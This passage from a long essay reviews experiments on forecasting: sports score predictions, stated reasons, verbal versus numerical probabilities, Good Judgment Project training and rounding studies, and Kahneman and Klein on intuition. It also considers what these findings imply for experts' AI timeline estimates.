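| What people predicted as well as the winner | Experiments | Share of picks for the favourite | Share among people who only picked winners |
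|---|---|---|---|
| The final score | 19 | 63.0% | 65.5% |
| Another relevant detail, such as each team's hits | 6 | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| An irrelevant detail, such as the temperature outside an indoor arena | 5 | 71.0% | 71.2% |

(In three of the experiments, some people predicted only the score, and Kelly worked out their winner from it. The rows cover different sets of games.)

Predicting scores lowered the share of wise picks by 2.5 percentage points, and the drop appeared in 17 of the 19 experiments. *Making detailed predictions makes predictions worse* (Kelly and Simmons, 2016), a set of slides for a talk on the project, gives an average drop of 2.9 percentage points. The slides cover a partly different set of experiments, including some in which participants could see how many points each team had scored so far that season. Kelly's dissertation leaves those experiments out because people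 predicting scores might have looked at the points and ignored the win–loss records.

Kelly describes the effect as small to medium, with a standardised size of 0.45. This is the 2.5-point gap divided by 5.5 points, the amount by which the gap typically varied from game to game. It measures how consistently the effect appeared across games and doesn't show that the typical fan's judgment changed much. Fans who only picked winners chose the underdog about 35% of the time, and predicting scores raised this to 37%.

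The effect disappears if one counts how many winners people actually got right. Kelly found no significant difference in accuracy across the 724 games, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose people pick the favourite in a fraction *f* of games, and favourites win a fraction *w* of them. If people are no likelier to pick the favourites that go on to win, the share of correct picks is

A = *fw* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *w*)

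and each point taken off *f* lowers A by 2*w* − 1 points. With *w* at 0.577, that multiplier is about 0.15. A 2.5-point drop in wise picks therefore costs about 0.4 of a point in accuracy, or one extra wrong pick in every 260.

Luck can easily hide a difference that small. In one of the experiments, which covered 39 baseball games, people who predicted only scores backed the favourite 67.4% of the time, compared with 73.3% for people who predicted only winners. The score group still got more winners right, 46.4% against 42.2%, because favourites happened to lose unusually often over those few days. In Halberstadt and Levine's basketball games, the favourites won so often that the multiplier was about 0.56. The same shift towards underdogs would have reduced accuracy more than three times as much there, which may be why they could find a difference with so few games.

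### How strong evidence loses weight

Kelly's explanation is close to the one Wilson and colleagues gave for the posters. A fan who has just predicted how many hits each baseball team will get is still thinking about pitchers and batters when predicting who will win, and they seem relevant. But a team's win–loss record already mostly reflects how good its pitcher is, because he has helped it win games. The fan effectively counts the pitcher twice and gives the record too little weight.

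Older experiments support parts of this account. Kelly describes one by Hall, Ariss and Todorov in which some people saw basketball teams' records and half-time scores, while others also saw the teams' names. Those who didn't see the names predicted the winners better. Those who did gave too much weight to the teams' reputations, which help to predict results but added nothing to the records and scores that participants already had.

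To test the explanation on the new data, Kelly estimated how much people relied on two facts that the experiments usually provided, the teams' win–loss records and which team was playing at home. Together these account for 66% of the variation in the bookmakers' probabilities. In evenly matched games, people who only picked winners were 17.0 percentage points more likely to choose a team if it had the better record, and 13.6 points more likely if it was at home. For people who predicted scores, these effects were 5.8 and 11.6 points smaller, so home advantage barely affected their picks.

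If this explanation is right, predicting details should do the most harm when the home team also has the better record, because giving less weight to either fact then makes people less likely to choose the favourite. Kelly found this pattern. Predicting relevant details lowered the share of wise picks by 4.8 points when the home team had the better record, but by only 0.9 points when the visitors did, because neglecting the record and neglecting home advantage then partly cancelled out.

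These results show that people relied less on the strong evidence, but not what they relied on instead, because Kelly couldn't observe what they were thinking about. People who answered more carelessly would also seem to rely less on both facts. The main evidence against carelessness is that people who predicted an irrelevant detail for every game, the temperature outside an indoor arena, picked winners about as well as those who didn't, even though that task is tedious too.

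Yoon and colleagues proposed instead that predicting scores makes people neglect their overall impression of the teams. Kelly asked 6,541 people the same questions about this, and those who predicted scores reported relying on overall impressions just as much as the others did. These are self-reports, so they can't rule the idea out completely. Kelly also tested whether thinking too hard was to blame by raising the reward for some games from 5 cents to 20 or 25. People said they thought harder about those games, but their picks were no worse.

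The weighting explanation implies that detail can sometimes help. Kelly gives the example of someone forecasting demand for a new wearable device who thinks buyers care mostly about computing power, when they care more about style. Predicting which features people will like could make that forecaster rely less on computing power and improve the forecast. So we can't tell whether detail will help or hurt unless we know which facts people already rely on too much.

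### The picks changed more than the probabilities

In nine of the experiments, Kelly also asked for something close to a probability. After making all their picks, people imagined each game being played 100 times and said how many times each team would win. These answers gave the market favourite more wins in 72.2% of cases among people who had only picked winners and 71.8% among people who had also predicted scores, a difference too small to mean anything.

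The sports experiments are hard to use as an argument against percentages. Predicting the score made people worse at picking a winner, but it didn't noticeably change which team they thought would win more often. Instead, their picks matched their own stated probabilities slightly less often, 79.9% of the time compared with 82.3% for people who hadn't predicted scores.

In the talk, Kelly and Simmons took an early version of this result to mean that detail makes people think "this time will be different", even though they still know what usually happens. But in the last three experiments, people were asked directly whether they had expected either team to play better or worse than usual, and the groups' answers didn't really differ. Kelly's dissertation doesn't rely on the probabilities as evidence of how people made their picks, because the results weren't consistent enough. The probabilities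 are also a crude measure, since Kelly only checked which team people gave more than 50 wins out of 100, so a fan could have moved from 55 to 90 without affecting the result.

### Going with your gut

Scientific American's article on Yoon's experiments ends by advising readers to trust their instincts. That advice goes further than the experiments do, and the evidence for it is poor. The best-known support came from the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis, who argued in his theory of "unconscious thought" that people make better complex decisions after a distraction than after careful thinking. In one study, participants read a long series of facts about imaginary cars. Of those who then solved anagrams for a few minutes, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who spent the time thinking about the choice.

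Many researchers then failed to replicate this result. The MIT Press Reader describes an experiment with almost 400 people that varied the distraction, the time allowed and the difficulty of the decision. On average 60% of participants chose the best option, and unconscious thought gave no advantage. Kelly's results are consistent with this. Fans who reported thinking harder made wise picks slightly more often, and thinking hard did not appear to hurt the picks of the 124 people who rated their knowledge of the sport most highly.

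A related effect called verbal overshadowing has held up better. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that people who described a face in words became worse at recognising it. In 2014 Alogna and colleagues published a replication from more than twenty laboratories, which found that the size of the effect depended heavily on timing. Describing a robber's face shortly before a line-up cut correct identifications by about 16 percentage points, but describing it straight after seeing it, with a delay before the line-up, cut them by only about 4. The effect may be weaker for judgments about AI progress, because faces are unusually hard to describe and AI researchers routinely discuss the evidence in words.

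Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that revising a forecast can make it worse. In *Going with your Gut*, Singleton, Reade and Brown studied 150 people who predicted the scores of all 380 English Premier League matches in the 2017/18 season. When participants revised a prediction before the match, they tended to make it worse, and they generally changed the number of goals by too much. Nobody had asked them to explain or expand their forecasts, so this is evidence about overreacting in the last days before a match. AI forecasters revise their timelines over months or years, during which they usually learn much more.

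### Percentages and felt uncertainty

Most of these experiments asked for reasons or extra detail, so they don't show whether a percentage is itself a bad way to express a belief. *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty* (Windschitl and Wells, 1996) compared percentages with verbal answers such as "very likely" in three experiments. The verbal answers were more sensitive to changes that affected how uncertain people felt, and they better predicted people's preferences and intentions.

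Windschitl and Wells suggest that a percentage scale makes people reason deliberately and apply rules, when they would normally rely on a more intuitive sense of how likely something is. Asking for a percentage may therefore change the uncertainty it is meant to measure, a concern reflected in the title of Windschitl's 1996 dissertation, *Investigating people's uncertainty without changing it*.

This is probably the best experimental support for Yudkowsky's fear that he loses something when he turns his intuitions into probabilities, but what he loses may not be worth keeping. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, a later paper by Windschitl, gives the example of a raffle in which you hold 22 tickets and other people hold 56. Your chance of winning is 22/78, or about 28%, no matter who holds the other tickets. Yet people's sense of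 certainty, and what they decide to do, depend partly on whether one rival holds many of the 56 or several people hold a few each.

The probabilities people state don't change in this way. In the raffle, the percentage therefore doesn't capture part of what people feel, but that feeling is wrong. Researchers who want to know what someone will do may be better off asking for words, as Windschitl has argued about beliefs about health risks. That doesn't mean words would be better for predicting what will happen.

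In 1993, Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick compared the accuracy of verbal and numerical probability judgments. Each participant chose a set of phrases and said what probability each one stood for, so that the experimenters could score both kinds of judgment on the same scale. The scores were virtually identical. People were somewhat more overconfident when they used words, and chose the middle of the scale more often when they used numbers. Participants had carefully defined their phrases, which people almost never do in conversation, so the experiment favored words more than ordinary use does.

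People interpret a forecaster's probabilities less accurately when they are given in words alone than when they are given in numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people, using a scale that assigned a numerical range to each probability phrase. People's interpretations matched the scale better when they saw numbers, with or without the phrase, than when they saw the phrase alone.

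### How much of this applies to AI timelines

Naming a year for human-level AI is similar to predicting a score. Someone who says 2035 has also answered the easier question of whether it will arrive by 2040, just as someone who predicts 3–1 has also named a winner. To choose between 2034 and 2036, a forecaster might start thinking about when a particular data centre will open or whether the next generation of chips will be late. These details matter, but the long-run growth in computing power already reflects many past openings and delays, so giving them extra weight would be the same mistake as counting the pitcher twice when predicting a baseball game.

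Giving a probability for a fixed year is more like the question about 100 repeated games, where Kelly found no harm. So if the sports results carry over at all, they are a reason to be more careful with "which year?" than with "how likely by 2040?". But nobody in these experiments predicted anything years away, and an expert who gives a whole probability curve isn't committing to a single year the way a fan commits to a score.

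Some AI surveys also ask about relevant details first. Grace and colleagues, for example, asked some respondents about surgeons and other particular jobs before asking about all occupations. Thinking about surgeons might distract respondents from better evidence about the general question, or it might equally remind them of obstacles they had forgotten. Kelly could use betting odds to tell which had happened in baseball, but no comparably well-tested standard exists for judging when AI will automate every job.

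The argument about intuition has the same problem. Fans have seen thousands of games and learned the results within hours, so they unsurprisingly know that a team's record matters. Similarly, in Wilson and colleagues' study of taste, most people could choose a poster they would still like three weeks later. Analyzing reasons did harm in these cases because the original judgments were fairly good. AI researchers have never seen human-level AI arrive, so they may have been giving too much weight to the wrong evidence all along. If so, writing out their reasons might help.

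The evidence on expertise is also mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their views after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people didn't. But Halberstadt and Levine's participants called themselves experts and still predicted worse when they gave reasons, as did the more expert participants in Yoon's experiments when they predicted scores.

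Research on planning may be more relevant than research on sports, because a timeline is partly an estimate of how long a project will take. Kelly describes studies by Buehler and Griffin in which people predicted how long they would need for tasks such as Christmas shopping and class assignments. Those who first thought about their future plans predicted less accurately. People in such studies usually expect to finish too soon, because they imagine the steps going well and forget how long similar tasks took before. An AI researcher who writes a step-by-step story of how AGI gets built could make the same mistake. Bio Anchors, however, gave a date that now looks too late rather than too early.

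Kelly also cites an experiment that better matches what went wrong with Bio Anchors. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail, with a last category for "all other problems", and asked how likely each one was. When the researchers removed some of the specific causes, people should have moved those probabilities into the last category. They moved far too little, so they underestimated the causes that were no longer listed. Cotra and Davidson's models similarly left out longer training runs.

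How long any harm lasts may depend on what the expert does with the answer. In the poster experiment, people's original opinions came back within weeks, so a researcher who enters a year in a survey and forgets about it may not be affected for long. Someone who publishes the year, defends it and plans around it has more reason to keep believing it. That difference would fit Yudkowsky's worry about putting weight on the numbers, but these experiments didn't test for it, because people mostly made a single batch of judgments and then left. In forecasting tournaments, by contrast, people put probabilities on many questions and find out how they did.

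## The case that numbers improve forecasts

Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, ran forecasting tournaments. In the first, five university research groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, which included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won. Its volunteers entered percentages on a website and could change them as often as they liked until a question closed.

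Tetlock and colleagues' case for numbers starts with scoring. Researchers can calculate a Brier score for a forecast of 70% but not for "a fair chance", because the phrase doesn't specify a probability. Forecasters can use their scores to see how they are doing and try to improve, and everyone else can use them to decide whose forecasts to trust. Numbers also distinguish beliefs that a single phrase would lump together, such as 85% and 97%. Finally, researchers can combine numbers from many people, which is hard to do with "likely" and "a real possibility".

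The benefit of combining forecasts is a matter of arithmetic. Let *x* be the outcome (1 or 0), *q*ᵢ each person's probability and *m* the average of those probabilities. Then

average of (*q*ᵢ − *x*)² = (*m* − *x*)² + average of (*q*ᵢ − *m*)²

The left side is the average person's Brier score. The first term on the right is the average forecast's score, so the average forecast beats the average forecaster by exactly the amount of disagreement. Suppose three people give 20%, 50% and 80%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25.

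Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between forecasters. If they all underestimate how quickly algorithms will improve, the average will too. The Good Judgment Project did better than simple averaging by giving more weight to people with good records, which it could do only because it had scored their earlier forecasts.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Many intelligence analysts doubt that fine distinctions between probabilities mean anything. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Friedman and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, tested this using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions in the Good Judgment Project.

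They first scored the forecasts as entered. Then they divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and scored them again. If the fine distinctions were only noise, rounding would not worsen the scores on average, and it might improve them by moderating forecasts that were too extreme.

The bins correspond to ways in which intelligence analysts express uncertainty:

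- Two bins stand for verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is probably true. Every forecast becomes 25% or 75%.
- Three bins stand for low, moderate and high confidence, and become 16.7%, 50% and 83.3%.
- Seven bins stand for a list of phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain". Friedman and colleagues tried seven equal bins and also the official US list of 2015, which has narrower bins at the two ends.

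Forecasts on the same question aren't independent, so they calculated one score for each group on each question, which left 380 data points instead of 888,328. The table gives the average percentage by which rounding worsened those scores.

| Group | Average Brier score before rounding | Official seven bins | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
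| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Grouping forecasts into two or three bins clearly loses useful information. Using seven bins loses very little, except for superforecasters, the top 2% of performers the project selected each year. For forecasters as a whole, the average loss from seven equal bins was 1.9%, which was not statistically significant, although the median loss of 1.2% was.

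Rounding forecasts to three bins can hurt an extreme forecast much more than a moderate one. Suppose a forecaster says 97%, and such events do happen 97% of the time. The expected Brier score is 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.029. Rounding changes the forecast to 83.3%, which adds the square of the 13.7-point change and raises the expected score to 0.048, or 64% worse. Rounding a calibrated forecast of 60% to 50% raises the expected score from 0.24 to 0.25, or about 4%.

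Precision matters most for forecasters who can correctly say that something is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Superforecasters did this often, and their median score was only 0.032.

The 562% figure is an average of the percentage changes on individual questions, and easy questions dominate it. If superforecasters scored 0.005 on a question, moving their forecasts to the correct side's midpoint would give 0.0625, a rise of 1,150%, although both scores are very good. The figure can't be the rise in the superforecasters' average score of 0.093, because that would make the new score about 0.62, and a forecaster who says only 25% or 75% can't score worse than 0.5625, even by being wrong every time. The median rise of 142% is a better guide to a typical question.

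The losses extended beyond easy questions. Friedman and colleagues found similar results across regions, topics and forecast lengths. When they divided the probability scale into seven equal bins, rounding made superforecasters' scores worse in every bin.

For other forecasters, rounding forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% made scores slightly worse on average but slightly better on the median question. It also improved their scores under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Many of these forecasters evidently said 98% or 2% when they should have given a less extreme probability.

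Rounding improves a forecast's expected score whenever the midpoint of the bin is closer to the true frequency than the original number was. For example, if events that a forecaster calls 97% likely happen only 85% of the time, rounding to 83.3% improves the expected score from about 0.142 to 0.128.

### What rounding can't test

Everyone in these data gave a number, and Friedman and colleagues then rounded some of the numbers. Their results show that rounding loses information, but not that asking for a number improves anyone's thinking, because the data include no comparison group of forecasters who weren't asked for one. If asking for percentages had damaged everyone's intuition equally, the rounding results could look the same.

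Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't randomly assign people to answer in numbers or words, but they give two reasons why this doesn't trouble them. First, an analyst who picks a phrase from the official list must already have decided roughly where the judgment falls between 0% and 100%. Second, nobody can tell whether to score "high confidence" as 70% or 90%.

The scoring problem is real, but the point about choosing a phrase holds only when the phrases have official ranges. When Yudkowsky wrote that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050", he wasn't choosing from a scale, and he worried that placing his intuitions on one might degrade them.

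Like the experiment by Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick, the rounding method assumes that phrases have agreed meanings, so the loss from saying "likely" in conversation is probably larger than the loss from using a seven-bin scale.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) compared numbers with words more directly, and its results were less encouraging. In survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, people who estimated probabilities as numbers were more overconfident than those who used words. The effect was strongest among those who were poor at estimating. The paper likens using numbers to speaking a second language, in which people make mistakes they could otherwise avoid.

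A larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), found no such effect in 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most answers were percentages, but a random subset used phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain", and the results did not differ meaningfully. Together, the two studies leave it unclear whether numbers increase overconfidence, and neither supports the idea that giving a number by itself improves an expert's judgment.

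### Training, teams and practice

The Good Judgment Project also ran randomized experiments, which are better evidence about what improves forecasts. The results support the use of explicit reasoning, but they can't isolate the effect of numbers because people in every group gave percentages.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project randomly assigned forecasters to receive either about 45 minutes of training or none. Training in probability taught people to look up how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for common errors such as overconfidence. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, where they could share news and criticise each other's reasoning.

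Both training and teams made forecasts more accurate, and teams helped more. In the second year, forecasts from the middle two weeks of a question had these average scores. (Mellers and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, so the table halves their figures to match the 0-to-1 scale used above.)

| Group | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.195 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.18 |
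| In a team, no training | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | 0.095 |

The superforecasters in the table are the first year's 60 best performers, whom the project placed in five elite teams. Their accuracy didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as it would have if they had just been lucky. But they also worked much harder than everyone else, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. That makes it hard to separate their talent from their effort and the help of good teammates.

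These results suggest that explaining a judgment does not always make it worse, although people in the jam and basketball experiments did worse after writing down reasons. Team members explained their views to each other, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate. One difference is that forecasters learned in training which evidence deserved weight, especially past frequencies, while the students who analysed jam had no such guidance.

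*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of the training experiments. Each year's course took less than an hour. Among people working alone, it improved Brier scores by 10% to 12% in the first two years and by 6% to 7% in the next two. The analysis left out people who had attempted 30 questions or fewer, so the groups compared weren't exactly the ones the project had randomized. Still, the effect is fairly convincing because it appeared four years in a row, with new questions each time.

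Past frequencies seem to have been the most useful part of the course. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the course's principles they had used, and those who cited comparison with similar cases had the best average score. The comparisons may not have caused the accuracy, since questions with obvious precedents may be easier. Principles about political knowledge, such as knowing which leaders have power, showed no overall link with accuracy.

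The evidence that scores teach people to forecast is weaker. All the forecasters could see their own scores and rankings, so the project had no comparison group without feedback. If feedback worked well by itself, people returning for another year should have beaten newcomers. Chang and colleagues found no significant improvement from a previous year's experience. In the second year, veterans and newcomers without training had the same average score. In the third, the veterans did 9% worse, though that year's newcomers included people who had already forecast for rival teams.

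Repeating a task many times in quick succession seems to improve calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback on their calibration after each of eleven sessions of 200 questions. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it didn't carry over to questions with different content, even when people answered in the same format.

Forecasters also learn little from feedback on a single event. In September 2011, forecasters in the tournament had to predict whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the rate for earlier four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the 0-to-1 scale for this question, worse than untrained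 people working alone, who scored about 0.66. Anyone judging by that question alone would have concluded that training and teamwork made forecasts worse.

### Asking for reasons against

If overconfidence is the main problem, it helps to know whether people misjudge the evidence or only choose the wrong percentage for how confident they feel. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found signs that people misjudge the evidence. They suspected that people first settle on an answer, then mostly notice the evidence for it.

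In their first experiment, volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They chose an answer and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. For a second set of questions, they first listed reasons for and against each answer in a table and rated each reason's strength.

Among the 68 people whose answers were usable, writing out the reasons cut overconfidence from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. People became slightly less sure of their answers and got more of them right, 67% compared with 63%. They can't have learned this from feedback, because they were given none.

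A second experiment, with 200 people, compared different kinds of reasons. Everyone first chose an answer. One group then wrote a reason supporting it, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

Writing down supporting reasons had no effect on calibration, presumably because people were already thinking of them. Writing down opposing reasons improved calibration, although the drop in overconfidence, from 7.4 points to 5.2, could have been due to chance. Writing one reason of each kind didn't significantly help, which surprised the researchers. The opposing reasons in that group were often qualifications of the supporting ones.

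Koriat and colleagues also found that people struggled to think of reasons against their own answers. In the group that had to do so, 11 of the 66 participants wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The result held with those 11 included.

Asking forecasters for their reasons can therefore mean very different tasks. A researcher who explains why AI will automate research by 2032 may only be rehearsing what they already believe. Explaining why it might not happen by then is more likely to change their number, and this experiment suggests that only this kind of counterargument has much chance of improving calibration.

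However, almanac questions are easy to test and have little to do with anyone's career, and the technique failed when researchers tried it on professionals predicting their own work. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers for the minimum result they wanted in a real case and the probability of getting it. The lawyers' average estimate was 64%, but they reached their goals 57% of the time. Lawyers with more years in practice were no better calibrated.

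The researchers randomly chose some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving a probability. This made no difference, as both groups gave an average probability of 64.3% and both were overconfident when they expected to win.

Lawyers may already know the weak points of their cases, so writing them down may add nothing. They also have to sound confident for their clients, and 18 of those asked for reasons declined to give any. AI researchers whose career or company depends on a particular approach could be in a similar position.

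### What carries over to AI researchers

AI researchers are seldom trained in forecasting and rarely have their predictions scored. The officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* are perhaps the most similar group that has been well studied. They are experienced professionals with good reasons to judge uncertainty well, but most of their organisations don't track how well they do. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but the officials showed similar biases when they predicted future events.

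Rounding would improve the scores of people this overconfident. The expected score on those 90% judgments is about 0.354. Changing them all to 75%, as the two-bin method does, lowers it to 0.278, and answering 50% each time would lower it to about 0.25. Untrained experts can therefore score worse when they give the kind of precise probabilities that help superforecasters.

Numbers can still be useful when experts are untrained. Because the officials gave percentages, researchers could find that judgments made with 90% confidence were right only 57% of the time. They could have measured this overconfidence from verbal answers, but only by first assigning numbers to the words. Two minutes of training significantly reduced it. The officials also answered the survey questions quickly, so their results reflect first impressions more than careful analysis. An AI researcher who fills in a long survey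 in a few minutes is probably giving first impressions too.

The larger difficulty is that AI timelines look much further ahead than the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, which were made an average of 76 days before the question closed. Someone who says in 2026 that there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2040 could wait 14 years for the answer, more than sixty times as long. Friedman and colleagues say their data can't describe forecasts that look several years ahead. Precision might be worth less over such periods, because more unforeseen things can happen, but nobody can tell how much less from questions that closed within months.

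A researcher could practise on AI questions that resolve sooner, such as how a model will score on a benchmark next spring. The feedback might stop them from saying 95% too readily. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants couldn't transfer their better calibration to new subject matter. Someone who becomes good at predicting benchmark scores might still have little idea when machines will be able to do every job.

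Using past frequencies, the most promising part of the training, is also harder here. A forecaster can count earlier clashes at sea to estimate the chance of another, but human-level AI has no earlier cases. Forecasters could instead compare it with major inventions, past predictions by AI researchers or the growth of computing power, and get very different dates. Chang and colleagues point out that comparisons helped in the tournament even though sceptics also called many of its questions unique, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. But those questions at least had many similar events in recent history to draw on.

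Mathematical ability may not make up for any of this. After Friedman and colleagues controlled for forecasting skill, numeracy, education and reasoning test scores barely predicted how finely the tournament's forecasters could usefully divide the probability scale. Training and teamwork did predict it. So did the number of questions a person answered, partly because more answers make small losses in accuracy easier to detect.

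Rounding forecasts to seven equal bins worsened the Brier scores of untrained people working alone by only 0.5%. If AI researchers resemble them, it hardly matters for accuracy whether a researcher says 62% or 65%. Very small probabilities are an exception, though the Brier score tends not to show this. With seven equal bins, a 3% chance of human-level AI within two years and a 0.3% chance would both become about 7%. If the true chance were 0.3%, rounding would add only 0.005 to the expected Brier score, but anyone deciding how much to spend on preparation would be using a probability more than twenty times too high.

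## The view that it depends on the kind of question and the kind of expertise

Writing down reasons hurt people who were judging jam and basketball games, while training in explicit reasoning helped forecasters in the tournaments. One way to reconcile these results is that intuition suits some questions and people, and analysis suits others. The best-known version of this view comes from Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists who expected to disagree. Klein had spent much of his career studying the successful hunches of professionals such as fire commanders, and Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition went wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they explain that they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition.

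### Two conditions for trusting a hunch

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition. The expert recognizes something learned from earlier cases, often without noticing what it is. They give the example of intensive care nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't say how they knew. Interviewers eventually identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had to justify a hunch from a textbook might have dismissed it.

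Hunches like this need two conditions. The environment must contain signs that are reliably related to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The outcomes can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn which bets pay off over time.

Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Firefighters can fail the second. If the heat shielding on a skyscraper's frame is unexpectedly damaged, a fire there still obeys the laws of physics, but a crew that has never seen such a fire has had no chance to learn how it behaves.

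Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting has almost no usable cues. They cite an earlier study by Tetlock, in which experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. In the later tournaments, though, some people were clearly skilled at predicting political events a few months ahead. The regularity of an environment therefore seems to depend on how far ahead the forecast is, as well as on its subject.

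Experts can't use how sure they feel to judge whether they meet the conditions. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, so people can feel sure of a consistent story built on flimsy evidence.

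### Engineers judging forty roads

Having the same experts use both intuition and analysis on the same material helps show which works better. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues did this with highway engineers in *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (1987). A longer technical report, *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (1984), gives the details.

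Twenty-one engineers judged 40 stretches of two-lane road in rural Colorado. They estimated three things about each road:

- how attractive it was, which the researchers checked against the ratings of 91 members of the public;
- how safe it was, checked against seven years of accident records;
- how many vehicles an hour it could carry, checked against the standard calculation in an engineering manual.

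The engineers had no theory of what makes a road attractive, a rough idea of what makes it safe, and an established procedure for calculating its capacity. They made each judgment in three ways. First they watched film strips of the roads, which left room for little but intuition. Later they saw bar graphs of each road's features, which encouraged a mixture of intuition and analysis. Finally they wrote a formula to calculate the answer. Hammond and colleagues measured accuracy by the correlation between an engineer's answers and the correct ones, and expected people to do best when their way of thinking suited the question.

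Analysis wasn't best for every engineer. On capacity, 11 of 20 engineers did better with the film strips or the bar graphs than with their own formula, and on safety 11 of 21 did. But the formula was compared with two other methods, and if all three had been equally good, it would have done worse than at least one of them for about 14 of 21 engineers. So the results don't suggest that analysis was worse than intuition.

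When rating attractiveness, 18 of the 21 engineers were most accurate with a formula, although intuition had been predicted to work best for this question. With no theory to guide them, most had listed the relevant features and added them up. The public's ratings followed almost exactly this kind of sum. A formula also weights the features the same way for every road, unlike a person watching films.

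Across all nine combinations of question and method, engineers were somewhat more accurate when their thinking suited the task, with an average correlation of about −0.35 between mismatch and accuracy. But this pattern came mostly from the capacity question. It was weak for safety and reversed for attractiveness. The engineers also all watched the films first and wrote the formulas last, so practice may have improved the formulas.

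The formulas occasionally failed badly. One engineer meant to give the less important safety features a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8, and the formula's correlation with the accident records was only 0.07. Another put an extra minus sign in a capacity formula and got a correlation of −0.57. Correcting that and one smaller mistake raised the correlation to 0.88 and moved this engineer from last place to first. As with Bio Anchors, other people could find these mistakes because the engineers had written down every step, which isn't possible when experts judge by impression.

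### When giving reasons helps

McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested whether the effect of giving reasons depends on the task. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, reports that one task was to judge how much people would like various advertisements and the other was to estimate facts such as the length of the Amazon. One group only answered, while another also gave reasons. Giving reasons made the judgments about advertisements worse and the factual estimates better.

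Hogarth explains this as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Intuition can be biased, for instance by whatever distances a person heard recently. Analysis can fail because the person doesn't know the right method or misapplies it, which is more likely when the problem is complicated. It's hard to list what makes an advertisement likeable, so a gut reaction may be the better guide, but most people can reason their way to a sensible estimate of a river's length. Hogarth makes the following predictions for different combinations.

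| | Easy to analyse | Moderately hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition badly biased | Analysis better | Analysis better | No prediction |
| Intuition somewhat biased | Analysis better | Little difference | Intuition better |
| Intuition nearly unbiased | No difference | Intuition better | Intuition better |

Hogarth hadn't tested the scheme as a whole, and the engineers' ratings of attractiveness don't fit it well. Nobody knew the right method for rating attractiveness, yet writing a formula worked because a crude sum happened to be close enough.

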